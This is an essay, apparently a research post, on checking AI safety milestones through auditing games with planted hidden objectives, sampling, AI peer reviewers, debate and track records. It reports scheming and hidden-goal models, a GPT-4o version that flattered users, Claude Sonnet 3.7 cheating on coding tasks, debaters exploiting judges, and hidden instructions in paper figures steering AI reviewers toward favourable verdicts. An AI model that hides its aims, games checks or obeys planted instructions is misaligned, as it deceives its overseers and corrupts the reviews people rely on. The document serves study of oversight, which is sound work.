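A more ambitious response is to find a number that measures progress on the judgement itself. Marks (2025) proposes this in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* for audits, in which investigators examine a model for worrying behaviour or goals. People who work on making AI systems faster know what they are trying to improve and can tell whether they have succeeded, but he says alignment researchers often can't, so they argue about which approaches work and defer to a few influential people.

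His proposal builds on "auditing games", in which one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* covers an early case. Anthropic gave a model the hidden objective of doing whatever it predicted would score well with the programs that rate AI replies, and then detected that objective.

Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic later built AI agents that carry out audits. They ran the agents many times with different tools and compared their success rates. Tools for looking inside the audited model and a flexible search of its training data helped most. Marks suggests that an auditing researcher's job could be to build tools that raise the agents' success rate on a standard set of test models.

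He says that this is the right kind of measure but that it isn't ready. His team had only one good test model for open-ended audits, so it had to develop and test its agents on the same model. People who know the hidden flaw may also unintentionally steer an agent towards it, because most of the work in an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis.

Richard Ngo, replying to Marks, objected to the whole approach. He argued that the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. Predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would explain was about as hard as coming up with the theory. He thinks physicists after Galileo would have missed most of what followed if they had devoted themselves to improving a few chosen numbers. He also thinks a bad metric is worse than none because it leads people astray.

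Marks agreed about bad metrics but said critics should judge the particular metric he was proposing on its merits. He added that researchers can demonstrate an insight afterwards by solving a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945 when they built a bomb far more powerful than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

A success rate can confirm that auditors have become better at a known task, but it can't show that the task rests on a mistaken idea of what makes models dangerous. A team that relied only on such a score would probably abandon an unfamiliar theory before it had time to improve any results. To avoid this, the team could pursue some of its research without a score and design tests for new ideas once they arise. Someone would still have to decide which ideas deserve the time.

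Other commenters were concerned about the test models. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, liked the proposal but worried that the test models would differ too much from the systems he fears most. Present models are bad at keeping secrets, so provoking them works well, but he doesn't expect that to work on more dangerous systems. Fabien Roger thought that building good test models was the hardest and most valuable part. In his view, a tool usually either exposes a given flaw easily or misses it altogether, so the average success rate matters less than which flaws the tools can't find.

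### Rewriting a vague milestone

Suppose a company's milestone is "we have established that our new model is not scheming". Its researchers could replace this with a milestone that they can check:

*One team trains 20 models with hidden flaws and 20 similar models without them, and seals a list of the flaws. AI auditors that have never seen the list get 48 hours with each model. They must correctly describe the flaw in at least 18 of the 20 flawed models, and report a flaw in none of the others.*

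Confirming this takes little skilled time. If the team has written down in advance which descriptions count as correct, one person could check 40 answers against the list in about ten hours, at 15 minutes each. Anything else the auditors wrote would not add to that time.

Building the test takes much longer. Marks estimates that the model with the hidden objective took one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months. At that rate, 20 flawed models would take 30 to 60 months of work. The company could reuse the models with fresh copies of the auditors, as long as the people improving the auditors didn't learn the answers.

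The new milestone also says less than the old one:

| The original claim | What the test confirms | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| It concerns the new model | Auditors can find flaws in 20 other models | Any direct conclusion about the new model |
| It covers every hidden objective | Auditors can find the kinds of flaw that the builders chose | Flaws that nobody thought of or knew how to build |
| It covers objectives that arise by themselves in training | Auditors can find flaws that people put there | Flaws that don't leave the traces that planting leaves |
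| It holds however well the model hides its aims | Auditors can find flaws in models that hide them as well as the test models do | Models that are better at hiding |

Planting a secret in a test model can leave traces, which is a practical problem. Marks explains that his team trained the model on documents that more or less stated the secret, so an auditor who found one could work out most of the answer. A real scheming model would probably have no such documents in its training data.

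The company can recover some of what is lost by running the same auditors on the new model. If it began with a 20% chance of scheming and the auditors catch 90% of scheming models, finding nothing lowers the risk to 2.4%. If they catch 90% of planted flaws but only 30% of real scheming, the risk falls only to about 15%. The 90% figure comes from the test, where 18 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, but nobody knows how to measure the detection rate for real scheming.

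Marks suggests narrowing this gap by testing auditors on flaws that arose by accident. Auditors could examine a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users, or Claude Sonnet 3.7, which sometimes cheated on coding tasks. But these flaws were visible enough for users or developers to notice, so finding them would be weaker evidence that auditors can find flaws a model works to conceal.

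Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals, contains a milestone of each kind. One goal was to build an automated system that would attack the company's own safeguards and find more than outside experts do. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had succeeded. It compared the system with people who had competed for rewards by trying to get past its filters for biological weapons questions. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons, across eight questions and three generations of filter, and matched it in the other. Outsiders would need the scoring rules and the entries to confirm this, but not the system's code or logs. Anthropic still had to judge that the system's findings were more substantial overall, which was the test it had set.

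The alignment goal was vaguer. Anthropic originally said that it would thoroughly challenge its own arguments that its models were aligned, and that tools for examining a model's internals should provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". In October it reported that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about each model, included evidence from these tools. It also reported that it had challenged its arguments using model organisms, though less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal in its current form while it considered which goals work best for alignment.

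Anyone can check whether a system card includes evidence from inside the model, but that doesn't show whether the evidence added anything. Marks's experiment suggests that a better criterion is whether auditors find more planted flaws with tools for looking inside the model than without them.

The same update describes a check on a sample of Anthropic's training data, which found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic stopped running the check routinely, and a later repeat also found nothing. The data may well have been fine, but the check may also have missed the same problems as the existing reviews. Anthropic could test this by planting faulty examples in the sample and seeing whether the check finds them, at least for the kinds of fault it can think of.

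A company can also report its judgement without claiming to have reached a milestone. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described how much risk of sabotage it saw, but said it wasn't arguing that it had achieved any predetermined level of risk. The people who decide on a release then have to judge how much risk they will accept and how far they trust the estimate.

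## Handing the check to samples or to other AI systems

When a milestone has no quick test, somebody has to read the outputs it depends on. A team can save time by reading only some of them, or by having AI systems read them all. A critic will object that a sample leaves most of the work unread, and that someone must also check the AI systems' reviews.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose a milestone rests on 200 outputs, ten of them have a flaw, and a person picks 20 at random and reads them. The first flaw escapes her if it lies among the 180 outputs she doesn't read, which has a probability of 180/200. If it does, the second flaw escapes with a probability of 179/199, because 179 of the other 199 outputs are unread. Carrying on to the tenth flaw gives:

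180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191 ≈ 0.34

So she reads at least one flawed output about 66% of the time. If only one of the 200 outputs is flawed, her chance of reading it is 20/200, or 10%.

The reader also has to notice the flaw. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which journal reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted in a manuscript, and training the reviewers hardly helped. The table compares a reader who notices every flaw she reads with one who notices 30% of them.

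| Outputs read, of 200 | One flaw: perfect reader | One flaw: 30% reader | Ten flaws: perfect reader finds at least one | Ten flaws: 30% reader finds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 3% | 66% | 26% |
| 50 | 25% | 7.5% | 95% | 54% |
| 100 | 50% | 15% | 99.9% | 80% |
| 200 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 97% |

Sampling works well for milestones that tolerate some errors. Suppose agents transcribe old handwritten river records, and hydrologists can use the transcripts as long as fewer than 1% of the pages contain a mistake. If someone carefully compares 300 random pages with the originals and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. She needs to check about 300 pages whether the agents transcribed 3,000 or 300,000.

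But 1% of 300,000 pages is 3,000 pages with mistakes, and a single mistake can invalidate a long proof or a safety argument in which every step has to hold. For milestones like these, a sample is little better than no check, because a person would have to read 190 of 200 outputs to have a 95% chance of reading the only flawed one. Full review may not be much of a check either, since a reader who notices 30% of flaws (the bottom row of the table) will probably miss the one that matters even if she reads everything.

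These figures hold however the flaws are distributed, as long as people randomly choose which outputs to read. Otherwise, the distribution matters. Suppose ten agents wrote 20 outputs each, and one careless agent made all ten flaws. Someone who picks one agent at random and reads all its work has a 10% chance of seeing a flaw. Someone who reads two random outputs from each agent also reads 20 but has a 76% chance. People should draw the sample only after the agents have submitted everything, as with the random vectors in Freivalds' test.

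A team can also choose to read the outputs it thinks are most likely to be flawed. If it can identify 40 outputs that together have an 80% chance of containing the only flaw, reading half of them gives a 40% chance of finding it, four times the chance from reading 20 at random. If the team misjudges which outputs are risky, this may be worse than choosing at random, so it should spend some of its reading time on a random sample of the rest.

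### What AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer can read every output, so it doesn't need to sample, but it may overlook flaws in what it reads. Researchers measure this by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewer reports. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three faulty copies of each paper, nearly all with four errors: a false statement about a cited paper, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a more general fault, such as an abstract that contradicts the text. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. Twelve reviewing systems read the faulty copies, and an unaltered copy to test for false alarms.

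| Share of planted errors found, % (astrophysics / machine learning) | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Claude Code, one-sentence instruction | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 |

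Results varied widely with the choice of model and instructions. Given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, three leading models found between 12% and about 60% of the astrophysics errors. Two small models trained specifically on reviewing found less than 3%. Knowing that an AI reviewed the research is therefore of very little use without knowing which AI was used and how.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checked the astrophysics papers differently depending on its instructions. With the short instruction, it read each paper and replied. With the detailed one, it wrote and ran scripts to test the numbers, but it never opened a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, has to open the cited papers, and it found many more of the astrophysics citation errors than the other models did. It had no such lead in machine learning, probably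 because the other models had already learned the literature.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the points they raised about the unaltered papers were clearly wrong. Mathematical objections were wrong much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Even correct objections take time to investigate. Skepthical raised about seven points per unaltered paper, since real papers have faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At those rates, a team would need 67 hours to investigate every point raised against 60 outputs, more than half of the 120 hours it would need to read them. The team would save much more time by investigating only objections that, if correct, would show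 the milestone had not been met.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested a wider range of faults by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged its absence. The judges in the study-contract experiment were also weak at detecting omissions.

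Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the best systems also made the most comments, about 50 to 70 per paper. The 71% also depends on how hard the errors were to find. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly every error, so he made a harder one. Still, he notes that *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar best result, 71.6%, for errors in 74 papers from eight fields.

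These rates are more than double those of the human reviewers in the older trials, but the comparison is rough because the papers and errors were different. Kim and colleagues compared the criticisms that people and models made of the same papers. The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The models made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, often because they lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions or lost track of long supplementary files. All these models are older than the ones Gusev and Bernal Neira used, and newer ones probably do better.

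Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that people should compare AI review with the human review they actually have, which is a fair standard. In their own corpus, agents had found and corrected every known error before any person looked at the work. They didn't have people review the same material independently, so they can't say whether people would have found those errors.

### Misleading a reviewer

Authors can influence AI reviewers without improving the research. Torres describes an experiment in which four models decided whether to accept 200 papers that journals had already published. The models accepted 4%. When the instructions included one more sentence, which said that the authors had already revised the manuscript once, they accepted 18%, and one model's rate rose from 15.5% to 68.5%. *Position*, a paper that opposes automating peer review without rigorous evaluation, reports that having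 a language model rewrite a paper can significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. Torres also reports that the researcher Nick Brown found hidden instructions in the figures of published papers telling AI reviewers to give a favourable assessment.

Agents whose work counts only if an AI reviewer accepts it might learn the same tricks. A team can make this harder by writing the reviewer's instructions itself and keeping the agents' descriptions of their own work out of them. It should also ask the reviewer for specific faults instead of a verdict, because a person can check whether a fault is real but can't quickly tell whether "accept" reflects the quality of the research or the style of the writing. The experiments with framing and rewriting measured only verdicts and scores, so they don't show whether the same tricks can hide a specific error.

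### Shared blind spots

If reviewers missed errors independently, using several would quickly solve the problem. Three reviewers that each miss 30% of errors would together miss only 2.7%. In practice, models often make the same mistakes. Statisticians express this as the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, so they were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer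 than one such case.

Using different models as judges reduces shared errors somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But judges shared errors regardless of model family, instruction style or seed, and ten judges that compared pairs of answers were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

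Using different methods may help more. Skepthical and the well-instructed Claude Code both use the model Claude Opus 4.7, but they check numbers in different ways, and the numerical errors they found overlapped little more than chance would predict. Given their separate detection rates in astrophysics, the two together would miss only about 2% of those errors. Combining reviewers that look for faults also helps in a way that combining voting judges doesn't, because only one reviewer needs to find a fault for it to be reported.

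Human reviewers differ from one another much more than AI reviewers do. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers of the same paper shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Each AI reviewer could raise at most five points, which may have led them to choose the same prominent ones. A team that already uses two AI reviewers would probably learn more from adding a human reviewer than from adding a third AI reviewer.

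Shared assumptions matter most when the reviewer resembles the author. In Anthropic's study of alignment failures, the same model both proposed methods and monitored their code. Torres mentions a protein-design team that gave one agent the separate job of reviewing the others. This helped, but some errors got through because the agents shared assumptions.

### Debate

Another approach, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is to make AI systems argue so that a person has to examine only the point on which the systems disagree. Two systems defend opposite answers, and a human judge or a weaker model decides between them.

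Suppose an AI system, Alice, reports the total of a million rainfall readings. Checking this directly would take a million additions. Instead, Alice writes down the running total after every reading, and a rival system, Bob, picks out a line as wrong. A judge then checks only that line's addition. If Alice's final total is wrong, at least one line must be wrong, so Bob can find it and win. If every line is right, any line Bob picks will pass.

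In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the judge has to read when each step of a computation combines two bits. The judge reads enough bits to know which step Bob has named, plus three to check it. For a computation with s steps, that is log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. The paper also proves that if a debate of manageable length can settle a question, the judge can do so by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. If this worked for research, it would be the kind of check milestone steering needs, because the work under a milestone could grow a thousandfold and the judge would read only about ten more bits.

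The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, a judge who makes no mistakes, and a question that breaks down into steps the judge can check. Real research may meet none of these conditions. One known problem is the obfuscated argument, which is so long and tangled that Bob can't find the faulty step even though he can tell the conclusion is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a partial solution in which a prover breaks its claim into smaller ones and an estimator judges how likely each is to be true. An honest prover can always win if the smaller problems are solvable and the breakdown is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover using about as much computation as the prover. But the method doesn't distinguish true arguments from false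 ones when they are unstable, so some true results would fail the check. This could easily happen to a safety assessment that multiplies many uncertain estimates.

Experiments have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three short turns each. Human judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser arguing for one side didn't help. When groups of judges took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%.

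Debate evidently helped people, but guessing would have been right half the time. A check that is wrong in 35% or 42% of cases can't confirm a milestone. The debates also hardly tested the mechanism in the theorem, because they were short exchanges of argument that didn't end in a single step the judge could verify. Weaker AI judges did not benefit consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which may have been chance.

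Carro and colleagues also summarise other experiments on debate. It has helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but without that advantage it has not consistently beaten asking the judge directly. In a 2026 experiment on mathematical reasoning, training by debate improved accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

Shared blind spots affect debate too. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model and both miss a flaw in Alice's argument, Bob can't point it out, and the judge will side with Alice. A team could test for this by planting flaws in Alice's argument and counting how often Bob finds them.

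### Trust earned on checkable work

If nobody can check a result, even with help, people can still judge how far to trust it by looking at how the system that produced it behaves on work they can check. Carlsmith thinks that this kind of process-focused evaluation could be extremely powerful, even without much insight into the model's internals, provided that the system isn't scheming.

Nobody has confirmed that an AI reviewer's error rates on papers people can check predict its error rate on papers they can't. Suppose the reviewer makes mistakes on 1% of easy papers, 2% of moderately hard ones and 4% of the hardest papers people can check. Extending the pattern gives 8% at the next level, but the true figure could be 50%, and people can't measure it. They can test the method by predicting the 4% from the two easier levels. A correct prediction makes the next one more believable, but the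 pattern may still change at exactly the point where people lose the ability to check, and a scheming system could cause that change on purpose.

However, people often call work uncheckable when it only takes too long to check every time. Refereeing all the unformalised results among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts might take an expert years, but experts could referee ten at random in about 100 working days and compare their conclusions with an AI reviewer's. Ten matches out of ten would be weak evidence, since the reviewer could still be wrong up to 26% of the time, but the evidence would come from the kind of work the reviewer is meant to check. For questions such as a result's importance, Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest waiting to see whether others use or replicate it. Waiting would not work for a claim about how a much more capable system will behave, because the answer would come too late.

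### Where the chain of checkers can stop

People don't need a new chain of checkers for each output, because they can stop at something they examine once and then use on many outputs. If each output did require a new chain, the critic's objection that every checker needs another checker would be fatal.

| Where the chain stops | What people examine | What they take on trust | Human time as output grows |
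|---|---|---|---|
| A small proven checker | Its code or a proof about it, and the criterion it tests | The axioms and the hardware | Only the time to check each new criterion |
| A reviewer measured on planted errors | Whether it found the errors they planted | That real errors resemble the planted ones | The same for each test, but a new model needs a new test |
| A trusted track record | Past results that somebody later confirmed | That the new work resembles the old | Very little, until the work or the system changes |

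A small checker that has been proven correct is the best end to a chain of checks, but it works only for claims that people can state formally, such as those checked by proof kernels. Small size is not enough without that proof, which the Purdue agents' first certificate checker lacked.

Planted errors end the chain differently, because a person who plants an error already knows where it is and doesn't have to be better at finding errors than the reviewer she is testing. The recent benchmarks haven't fully used this advantage, because AI models planted the errors and decided whether a review had found them. Zubeldia and colleagues had three models make each decision, and all three agreed in 93.5% of cases, but the models could share a mistake, and a person checked the decisions for only one paper. A person could check a random sample of 300 of the roughly 4,000 decisions in ten hours, at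 two minutes each, and this would take no longer if agents wrote a million more papers.

It is harder to know whether planted errors resemble real ones because, according to Litvak, nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts regularly check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A field could then leave a kind of result to AI reviewers for as long as audits show that they judge it no worse than people do. Sampling suits these audits because it is better for estimating an error rate than for finding a single fatal flaw.

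A track record is the weakest of the three, because people usually didn't choose its cases to test anything. But it is often the only one available for judgements of importance or direction, where people can't write a formal criterion or plant an error with an agreed answer.

None of these stopping points eliminates the risk, so where a false pass would do great harm, a team may want another check that differs from the earlier ones. In Litvak's test, the best model caught 71 errors, the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding two commercial reviewing tools raised the total to 93. Another reviewer of the same kind would probably miss the seven omissions that all of these missed, but checking each paper against a simple list of required disclosures could catch some of them.
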